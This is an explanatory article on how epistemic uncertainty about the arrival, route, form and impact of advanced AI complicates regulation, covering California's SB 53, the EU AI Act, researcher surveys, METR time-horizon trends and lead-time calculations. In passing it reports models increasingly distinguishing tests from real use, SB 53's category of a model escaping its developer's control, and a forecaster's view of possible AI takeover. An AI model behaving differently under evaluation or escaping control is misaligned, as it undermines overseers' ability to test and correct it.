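# Epistemic uncertainty in regulating possible future advanced AI systems

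## What a regulator has to know before writing a rule

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more knowledge could in principle reduce it. It has become a practical problem in law because scientists, campaigners and some companies now ask legislators to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than any that exist. Nobody yet knows whether or when such systems will arrive, how engineers will build them, what form they will take, or what good and harm they would do. But a statute has to specify who must comply, what they must do and when their obligations begin, and each of those choices depends on a guess about at least one of these four unknowns.

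### The terms

Advanced AI here means AI systems substantially more capable than those now in use, whatever their design. Three narrower terms are also used. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. Mahler (2022), in *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, contrasts it with narrow AI, which excels only within a specific context; a chess program is the usual example. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effect, a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

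AGI has no agreed test. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, points out that the words "artificial", "general" and "intelligence" depend on one another for their meaning, and that psychologists have no accepted account of general intelligence even in people. Two informed observers can therefore disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

Which of these terms a lawmaker chooses determines what an enforcer must measure. A law about AGI needs a test of ability across many tasks. A law about transformative AI needs a measure of social change, which is available only after the systems have been in use for some time, too late for duties that should apply before release. A law about superintelligence needs examiners who can grade work that is better than the best human work. A term that serves engineers well as a research goal may be useless in court. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas separates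 technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes for seeking a definition in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023).

A US bill that regulated "superintelligence" without defining it could now cover every chatbot in a federal office, or only systems that do not exist. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*) and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In December some agencies were still writing "AI". Outside government, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human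 abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### Three kinds of not knowing

Uncertainty is epistemic when more information could reduce it. A family about to buy an old house may not know whether the wiring behind the plaster is sound or dangerous, but an electrician could find out in an afternoon. A gambler rolling a fair die already knows that each number has a one in six chance of coming up, and no amount of study will improve that prediction.

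Analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or even the list of possible outcomes. A sixteen-year-old choosing a trade to work in until 2075 faces this kind of uncertainty. Advisers disagree about how likely the trade is to survive and what might end it, and no one can yet name some of the jobs that will compete with it.

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where someone can calculate the odds or count them from past cases, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody has a sound basis for a number. A fire insurer deals with risk because records of past fires let it estimate roughly how many houses will burn, even though it cannot tell which ones. No comparable record exists for advanced AI.

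The uncertainty about all four missing facts is epistemic, since time will settle them. That helps little if the law is due first, and much of the uncertainty is also deep. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, gives two examples. On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, generative models did no better than chance until they reached some scale, then became much better, and nobody could predict when the jump would come. The cost of building a model was just as hard to predict. A leading model built from scratch cost more than $100 million, yet a team built Vicuna from a publicly available model for $300 and claimed that it came close to the leading models of the time. If the expensive method is the only one that works, a regulator will face a handful of firms, but if the cheaper one works too, the technology could spread the way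 encryption software did.

Some of the information a regulator lacks already exists. The Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies' *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), a Stanford survey of AI laws, observes that knowledge and expertise about the technology reside mostly in private companies. A government can compel these companies to disclose what they know, but they cannot disclose what the next generation of models will be able to do, because they do not know either.

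### A statute in five parts

A regulatory statute has five working parts. The *target* is the class of things or people the rule covers. The *trigger* is the condition that brings a duty or power into effect, and the *duty* is what the covered party must then do. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence of danger must be before anyone has to act on it. The *updating procedure* sets out how the text will change as the technology changes.

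California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025, has all five. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text. The law mainly regulates developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This kind of cutoff is called a *compute threshold*. According to Macgillivray's figures, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so California's threshold is nearly five times that amount. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties.

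| Part | In SB 53 | Missing facts it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Models above 10²⁶ training operations, and their developers | Route (does ability come from training compute?) and form (is there one model with one developer?) |
| Trigger | Training a frontier model; deploying one; a critical safety incident | Arrival and form |
| Duty | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Impact and form |
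| Standard of proof | "Foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe | Impact |
| Updating procedure | Yearly review of the main definitions from January 2027 | Arrival (how fast does the frontier move?) |

The choice of which systems a rule covers is the part most likely to go wrong if regulators misjudge how AI will become more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, found that gains in ability increasingly come from refinement after initial training and from extra computing power during use. SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two methods of refinement, but does not mention the computing a finished model uses while it works on an answer. A system could therefore become more capable by using more computing for each answer without moving closer to the law's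 threshold.

Lawmakers have guessed wrong before about the form a technology would take. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that many states make it a crime to leave a car unattended. The drafters of maritime law had no reason to think about ships without crews, so they built the assumption of a crew into the definition, where it went unnoticed until the technology changed.

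Relying on foreseeability also weakens SB 53's standard of proof. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping the control of its developer or user. The act attaches no probability to "foreseeable". People can foresee fewer of the harms from a system they understand poorly, so the act can require less when caution would help most. The definition also excludes harm that builds up gradually rather than in a single incident.

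California's legislature evidently knew that it was guessing, since it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law. The yearly review offers some further protection against a wrong guess, but the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature has to enact them.

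Legislators can regulate even when they are missing facts. Macgillivray cites the American fuel-economy standards, which Congress created in 1975 without knowing whether carmakers could meet them. Congress set targets, let carmakers decide how to reach them, and relied on the Department of Transportation to learn what was realistic. Real-world fuel economy almost doubled by 2022, even though the standards did not change from 1985 to 2011. For AI, Macgillivray advises against any rule that depends on one particular answer about cost or trajectory. The precedent is encouraging, but regulating advanced AI is harder. Congress was missing only one fact in 1975, because it knew which machines it was regulating and could measure their fuel economy in miles per gallon. Lawmakers facing advanced AI are missing several, including what to measure.

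### Too early or too late

The best-known account of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but industries, investments and habits have grown up around the technology and made it hard to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He gave the example of cars, which would have been simple to build and use differently in 1908, when no one could have predicted the air pollution they would eventually cause.

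Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though writers on AI often cite it as if it were a law of nature. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite him far more than they engage with him. They recover his remedies, which were to keep several technical options open, to choose decisions that are easy to correct, and to avoid dependence on a few very large and specialised installations. The last is hard to reconcile with the AI industry's spending of hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

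Experience since 1980 has also made the dilemma look less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, restates it as a tension between knowledge and control and examines where regulators have coped. They have done well where a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new factory process produces waste whose chemistry is already understood. They have also done well with nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma. Little was known about rare accidents, but control was good because competent organisations ran a small number of plants and could build in several layers of protection. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 killed about 35 people directly and was projected to cause some 4,000 more early deaths, while coal-fired power in the United States caused an estimated 13,200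 deaths in 2010 alone.

The same article lists the kinds of risk that regulators handle badly, including newly identified causal mechanisms and capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. The second description fits general-purpose AI closely. How far the record applies to advanced AI depends on one of the missing facts, namely how widely the most capable systems will be run. Control might still be good if a few large facilities run them, as with reactors, but would be poor if cheap copies run everywhere. The article also warns that, across the whole record, regulation that lags and then catches up counts as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

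A second difficulty is the *pacing problem*, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. It would remain even if regulators knew everything, because legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write rules and courts are slower still. When opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop the machine, fearing that it might destroy the Earth, the court refused an interim order, and its spokesperson said that a decision on the merits could take several years. A regulator needs to know the *lead time*, the interval between the decision to regulate and an enforceable rule. If the lead time is longer than the interval between the first warning and the first serious harm, a regulator that waits for the warning will not have a rule in force in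 time to prevent the harm.

Bengio and colleagues combine these concerns in what they call the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge's concern about late regulation is that the technology has become hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the harm that happens during the wait.

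The dilemma is more serious for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity risks, but for risks from future capabilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Better testing before release is of limited help because the results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

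Some lawyers think regulating too early is a greater risk than regulating too late. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation, and that AI's core problems are not so different from those the law has long handled: "Fraud is still fraud." The argument is convincing for fraud, and it matches the finding that regulators cope well with harms that work in familiar ways. It is much less convincing for harms that work in new ways, or that are too large for any court to remedy afterwards.

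### From 2016 to 2026

In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on preparing for the future of AI, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The committee expected general AI to be at least decades away and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should carry little weight in current policy. It reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those worries were justified: addressing current security, privacy and safety problems, funding research on longer-term ones, and monitoring the field for early warning. This approach works as long as every protective measure can wait for the warning, and the pacing problem, the tendency of regulation to lag behind technology, gives a reason to doubt that they all can.

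In 2022, Mahler similarly put the regulation of existing narrow AI first. He was examining whether the European Union's draft AI Act was relevant to AGI, and he judged the darkest scenarios highly controversial and uncertain. The 2021 draft directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI. According to the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, negotiators later added provisions on general-purpose models, which moved part of the law's focus from particular uses to the technology itself. Doker cites Mahler's point that once developers have deployed AGI without specific rules, the chance to shape its introduction is gone, and there may not be enough time or expertise to regulate it.

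Maas's review of the field, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), maps the unknowns rather than ranking present problems against future ones. He calls these unknowns "strategic parameters", meaning features of the world that largely determine what kind of governance problem advanced AI will be. The technical ones include the forms AI might take, the paths towards it, the timelines and the impacts. He lists ten candidate paths, from scaling up existing methods to simulating a human brain, and notes pervasive disagreement about whether many of them, or any, would work. Disagreement about these parameters explains why policy debates on AI so often stall. People who disagree about a licensing scheme, for example, may really be disagreeing about a timeline. In later work, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Maas became sceptical of bans on particular AI techniques and proposed that regulators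 focus on capabilities, which would make a rule less dependent on which path leads to advanced AI.

By December 2026, several things that the 2016 committee could treat as remote had been observed. The committee saw a wide gap between narrow and general AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described single systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. During 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. By the time of the February report, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. Models also more often distinguished tests from real use, which weakens the tests a regulator would rely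 on.

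## Whether and when such systems will arrive

The committee that advised the White House in 2016 expected general AI to be at least decades away, and its advice depended on that forecast. Any statute on advanced AI also relies on a forecast, stated or not, because its start date makes sense only if the systems arrive around that time. Forecasters estimate arrival by surveying AI researchers, pooling the judgments of people with good forecasting records, extending measured trends, and writing scenarios.

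### Surveys of researchers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent gave three estimates for a milestone, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. The team fitted a probability curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves.

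Two of the milestones were almost the same. 
One question asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked 774 when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The averaged forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the two dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

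Nobody has explained the 69 years between those dates, though Grace and colleagues suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people more cautious. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 survey also put full automation of labour far later than the equivalent date for tasks, at 122 years away.

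A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. The estimated time until a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task was 17 years among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years among those who were given years and asked for probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the team weighted them equally, and the published date of 2047 partly reflects that decision.

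The answers also shift with recent events. The 50% date for tasks barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then became 13 years earlier in the twelve months that included the launch of ChatGPT. A survey of this kind is a good record of what informed people believed at the time, and the 2023 results are now dated. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

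### Forecasting panels

Organisers of forecasting panels try to supply forecasting skill by recruiting people who have predicted well before. The most accurate forecasters of geopolitical events are known as superforecasters. The organisers ask panel members for probabilities on precisely worded questions, combine the answers, and score them once the outcome is known. Some organisers also question the same experts repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so that changes in the results reflect changes of opinion and not a different set of respondents.

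An advantage of a panel over a survey is that its forecasts are scored, but the scores on AI have been poor. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

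This is awkward for a government that wants to rely on neutral forecasters, because the group with the best recent record also has the most to gain from high expectations. But eighteen months is a short test, and when progress is unusually fast, whoever predicted the most progress will look most accurate. Forecasts about advanced AI itself also can't be scored until it is too late to use the results to choose a panel.

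### Extending a trend

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the measure that now dominates the debate. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long human experts take on tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, and find the length at which the chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the time a person would need, and the model may finish in minutes.

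METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, the commentary *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That slowdown had not come by November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the doubling time was still 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

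In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published nine months earlier, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A 40-hour week is 80 times as long, or just over six doublings, which would take almost two years at 3.6 months each. Progress alone can hardly explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from the standard of success, since the report refers to tasks that agents complete "reliably" and METR's headline measure requires success only half the time. METR had also changed its set of tasks. A legislator who hears that AI can do "a week of work" should ask how often it succeeds.

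Using the trend to predict when advanced AI will arrive requires further assumptions, including how long a time horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had used time horizons to predict when AI could take over a leading company's programming, concluded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards, and that this choice can lead to vastly different predictions.

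Another assumption is that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has this property, unlike the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. A small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Whether progress is "exponential" therefore depends partly on which measure is plotted. The time a task takes a person is easier to interpret than most test scores, but a 20-hour task is not necessarily twice as hard as a ten-hour one.

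The most serious doubt is whether progress extends to tasks whose results are hard to check. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can train models on such work by rewarding correct answers. This is much harder when success is vaguely defined or slow to appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, including METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, which both lean towards work with checkable answers.

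METR's November update tested AI models on tasks that are harder to verify. The models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised by the results.

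### Scenarios

A scenario is a worked-out story of how events could unfold. To build one, people list the forces that could matter, called parameters, choose values for them and follow the consequences. The Brussels think tank CFG followed the example of climate scientists and the oil company Shell, starting with 25 parameters. Its project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the team had to revise the scenarios because AI kept changing.

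The *International AI Safety Report* draws on four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates. Shortages of data or energy could stall or slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and call the pace of future progress hard to predict. Legislators cannot get an arrival date from these scenarios, but they can use them to check whether a draft law would still make sense in each case. A law that works only if progress continues at its recent rate would fail in the other three.

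The other style of scenario follows a single path. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027, a forecast that many readers considered absurd. A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong in its details, but outsiders can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

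### The estimates of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a different kind of evidence, gathered inside a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the wide margins on these figures. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The main input to the estimate was a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from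 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

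Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The main milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company with the best human research team in the world would rather dismiss that whole team than give up its AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone now speeds up progress by 1.7 times, which fits counting the 80% on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then estimate the milestone's date in several ways.

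| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate | Recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of labour uplift | Reports by staff of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extension of automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
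| Uplift per point of a capability index | The speed-up set against benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to paths that match METR's estimate | METR's estimate and the model's own assumptions | February 2027, or later if the paths must also match a slower May |

All the writers now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

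The dates in the table agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error there would move several dates together. The group's earlier record is also a reason for caution. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of its model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers. The group has possible explanations for the miss but has not settled on one. Earlier in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one author's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters can reasonably revise their dates when evidence arrives, but legislators still have to work with dates that can shift by more than a year while a bill is under consideration.

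Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several revisions that followed METR's report. At one end of the range, the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months; at the other, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

### The case for later arrival

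The best sceptical evidence comes from AI's performance in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated by extending METR's trend were 33 times those AI actually managed inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario's estimates were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

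A factor of 33 implies little delay if the tasks AI can handle in real offices lengthen as fast as those in METR's tests. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would trail the tests by a year and a half. The case for much later arrival therefore depends on Naam's other finding, that the tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the test trend will be a poor guide to when such systems will arrive. But five months at one company is weak evidence for a long-run rate. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is based on about a year of scores, which is stronger evidence but still covers a short period at one company.

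In a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) called the model a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research, the most important step. Both camps accept that progress is rapid where a computer can check the answer. They disagree about how quickly that progress will spread to work that requires judgment, which nobody has yet measured well. The evidence rules out treating arrival before 2030 as a remote possibility, but it does not justify a law that works only if the systems arrive by then.

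### Arrival that outsiders cannot see

The first advanced AI system may run for months inside a company before anyone outside knows about it, because developers train, test and use models internally before releasing them. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, and they became public on 9 November.

Companies may also know more than they publicly report. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement and the private estimate could both be true, but a regulator who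 saw only the public statement would have thought Anthropic was further from a twofold speed-up than it was.

Even people who see the same data can disagree about whether a model has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. The previous report, from February, had led to a similar dispute. METR (2026) accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

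Unclear definitions add to the uncertainty about timing. One possible test is whether a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than its AI ones, but that choice is hypothetical and only the company could say what it would do. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to construct a more precise definition before anyone could test the prediction. It then gave the prediction a chance of about 6%, and a looser definition would have produced a higher number. If a law took effect "when AGI exists", a court would have to settle what counts as AGI.

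### Start dates, expiry dates and new agencies

Uncertainty about whether and when advanced AI systems will arrive affects every date in a statute regulating them. In setting the start date, lawmakers risk acting too early or too late.

Transition periods raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two years is an ordinary allowance in product regulation, but if METR's measure keeps growing at its present rate, the tasks that leading models can complete will become about a hundred times longer in that time.

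Expiry dates, or sunset clauses, protect against laws that outlive their purpose, but choosing one also involves a forecast. Suppose a legislature passes a law in 2027 that expires after five years. If the AI Futures Project is right, the law will be in force throughout the critical period. If the 2023 survey's date for tasks is right, the law will lapse 15 years before the systems it was written for arrive, perhaps after years in which it seemed pointless.

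Agencies need the longest preparation, because a government can change a date quickly but needs much longer to hire and train a team of examiners. If an agency opens before the systems exist, its staff can learn on current models rather than when harm is already possible. If this early spending on salaries proves unnecessary, it will be one of the less expensive mistakes a government can make here.

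The AI Act also shows how long it takes to make and apply regulation. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, four years and three months after the proposal. The Commission could fine the makers of such models only from August 2026. Duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Technical standards were late, and some member states had not yet named enforcement authorities. If the duties for most listed uses apply from December 2027, they will take effect more than six and a half years after the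 Act was proposed.

If a proposal made in December 2026 took as long as the general-purpose rules did, it would bind developers from March 2031, later than every date in the table above. Lawmakers can sometimes move faster. The European Parliament did not vote to add duties for general-purpose models until June 2023, and those duties applied about 26 months later, but they were added to a bill already in progress. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about a year later, on 1 January 2026, although it built on a bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

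### What a long lead time costs

A simple model shows how lead time and the chance of arrival combine. Let *h* be the chance that advanced AI arrives in any one year, given that it has not arrived already, and *L* the lead time in years. The chance of no arrival in one year is 1 − *h*, and over *L* years it is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *L* times. The chance that the systems arrive before the rule applies is therefore

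P = 1 − (1 − h)^L

Over a three-year lead time, a 10% yearly chance of arrival gives a 27% chance overall (1 − 0.9³), and a 35% yearly chance gives 73% (1 − 0.65³).

| Lead time | h = 10% | h = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (about the time SB 53 took) | 10% | 35% |
| 3 years | 27% | 73% |
| 4.3 years (AI Act, proposal to general-purpose duties) | 36% | 84% |
| 6.6 years (AI Act, proposal to the postponed high-risk date) | 50% | 94% |

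The higher value is close to the low end of the AI Futures Project's range for the probability that AI will beat top experts before 2028. The 2023 survey implies much lower values. Its date for a 50% chance that AI can do all tasks, 2047, corresponds to just under 3% a year, or about 8% over three years. Its date for occupations, 2116, corresponds to less than 1% a year, or about 2% over three years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore cuts the apparent risk of being late by about three quarters.

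The model assumes that *h*, the yearly chance of arrival, stays constant. The chance will rise over time if AI speeds up AI research and fall if data or energy runs short. Suppose it is 10% in the first year, 25% in the second and 50% in the third. The chance of arrival within three years is then 66%, and it would be the same if the figures came in the opposite order. The order does, however, change the value of acting faster. Cutting the lead time from three years to two reduces the chance of arrival within that time from 66% to 33% if the yearly chance is rising, but only to 63% if it is falling. Those who expect acceleration therefore have the strongest reason to save a year of legislative time.

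A constant *h* also does not allow for learning. A lawmaker who thinks that 10% and 35% are equally likely to be the true value of *h* should put the three-year risk at 50%, the average of the 27% and 73% that those values imply. If three years then pass without arrival, the lawmaker should raise the probability of the lower value to about 73% and expect a lower annual chance of arrival than before.

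The formula also simplifies matters for law by using a single arrival date and a fixed lead time. Abilities may arrive one at a time, with programming years ahead of judgment, so a rule could be too late for one danger and too early for another. The lead time can also change. Legislatures can act faster when they are frightened, as the European Parliament's 2023 amendments suggest, but only if they know about the danger, and the first signs may appear inside a company, where legislators might not see them.

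## By what technical route they will come

Legislatures want to regulate advanced AI systems because of what those systems will be able to do, but nobody can measure a system's capabilities before it is built. Duties that apply during development therefore need a proxy for capability that a developer can calculate in advance and an official can check afterwards. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The choice rests on a guess that the technical route to more capable systems will require bigger training runs.

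### Why training compute

There was good evidence for guessing that more training compute would produce more capable models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as its size, data and training compute increased. Training compute is also a convenient measure for regulation. A company has to plan its compute before it rents or buys the chips, so the figure is available months before the model exists. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups.

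For most language models the total follows from two quantities, the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of training tokens D (the words and fragments of words it learns from):

C ≈ 6ND

For a model with N parameters, processing one token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, so training takes about 6N operations per token.

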